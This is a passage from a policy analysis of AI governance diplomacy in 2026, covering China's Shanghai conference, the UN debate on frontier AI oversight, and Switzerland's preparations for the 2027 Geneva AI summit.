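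The February declaration doesn't appear in the Brookings review. This suggests that it wasn't prominent in the summer's diplomacy, but such omissions are common. In June, G7 leaders left out their own Hiroshima reporting framework for AI companies, which their governments had updated only a month earlier.

### The Shanghai conference

China held its World AI Conference and a high-level meeting on AI governance from 17 to 20 July. On the first day the chair issued a statement with 15 principles, according to a Hindi report from CRI (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. The report's headline uses the name "Shanghai Declaration", but a chair's statement is the host's own account and has no list of endorsers.

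The statement encourages cooperation between industry and universities, open-source technology, data security and wider use of AI across the economy. Several of these also appear in the New Delhi pillars, but China had promoted the spread of AI and open models long before February. There is no known reference to the Indian text in the principles, though CRI's summary covers only a few of them.

China's economic planning agency released a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries, which resembles the idea behind the Global AI Impact Commons. There is no evidence that the agency copied India, and such conferences often produce collections of success stories. The two governments could still save users some trouble by combining their entries.

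China also went further than India in building an institution. In Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in July 2025. Signing was a more formal step than endorsing the New Delhi declaration, but far fewer countries took it, none of them Western. Experts at the July meeting complained that the organisation was more about optics than clear commitments, much as critics had said of the New Delhi declaration.

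### Frontier AI at the General Assembly

By September, some governments wanted much more on safety than the February declaration contained. Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reports that during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, leaders called for stronger oversight of frontier AI, with common safety standards and ways to verify that developers meet them. Finland and Norway led an initiative for closer international cooperation. The article describes these as proposals and does not report that leaders adopted any text.

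Finland and Norway had both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't contain the word "safety". Their initiative shows that this endorsement hadn't committed them to India's order of priorities. The initiative is still consistent with the declaration, which rules out very little.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, responded by warning that AI must not create new divides. He wanted countries of the Global South to use their existing platforms to make their concerns heard. The same reasoning was behind the February summit, though this debate was about frontier models. Outlook India's summary of the debate doesn't mention the declaration, and Jaishankar could have made his point without it, since India had been making the same point for years.

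Inclusion and oversight are compatible. If a few countries wrote the safety standards for frontier models, other countries would have to live with rules they had no part in making, and might lack the staff to check whether a developer had followed them. Jaishankar's concern is therefore a good reason to give more countries a role in oversight, but not to postpone it.

### Did the summer's security incidents change the mood?

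There is little evidence that the new interest in oversight came from the summer's AI security incidents, particularly the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's tests of unreleased models. At the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe, one anonymous expert argued that the breach made the lack of outside insight into AI companies' safety practices more alarming, but this doesn't show that any government changed its position.

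The experts also attributed the growing agreement about risks partly to two scientific reports, the UN panel's and the International AI Safety Report, which cover many of the same dangers.

Some government action also came before the breach. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for AI developers to give the American government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The EU, by contrast, postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. The incidents may have strengthened a concern that some governments already had.

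Measures to control frontier AI can also make access less secure. After the US government delayed the release of Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, wanted reassurance about their access to American models. Any country that buys access to foreign AI has the same worry, and the voluntary Charter in the declaration's first pillar can't protect it if another government restricts that access.

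### Switzerland's plans for 2027

Switzerland will hold the next summit in the series in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, announced the dates at the UN Dialogue. He spoke there for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and called for AI to be "firmly anchored" in those rights. He also named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. Switzerland had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention human rights or any specific threat.

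According to La Télé, the Swiss also want the summit to address how everyone, including developing countries, can take part in AI. They hope to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses, and Rösti said governance had to be "operational". These aims overlap with India's, and ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) describes a formal handover between the two hosts.

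In August the Swiss government chose "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the motto for the 2027 Geneva summit. It set two priorities: AI as a source of innovation, well-being and social progress, and the reliable and responsible development and use of the technology. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), which reports the decision, mentions neither the seven pillars nor the two Commons. The priorities could cover both, but they could also cover almost any AI project. They also leave open how much time the summit will spend on severe risks from frontier models, since "responsible" development could mean correcting bias in a recruitment tool or preventing a model from helping someone build a weapon.

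Fabiola Gianotti, who headed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will carry out the plans. Her appointment may encourage people who want a CERN-like institution to audit AI models, but the government said it chose her for her experience running a complex international scientific organisation. The budget for organising the summit is about 6 million francs. Rösti expected success despite the rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

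India will have some say in the preparations for the Geneva summit. Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026) reports that, after talks with Modi in New Delhi in early October, Parmelin called India a key partner for the summit and supported fair access to AI's benefits, research and knowledge. India could use that role to put the Commons platforms on the agenda.
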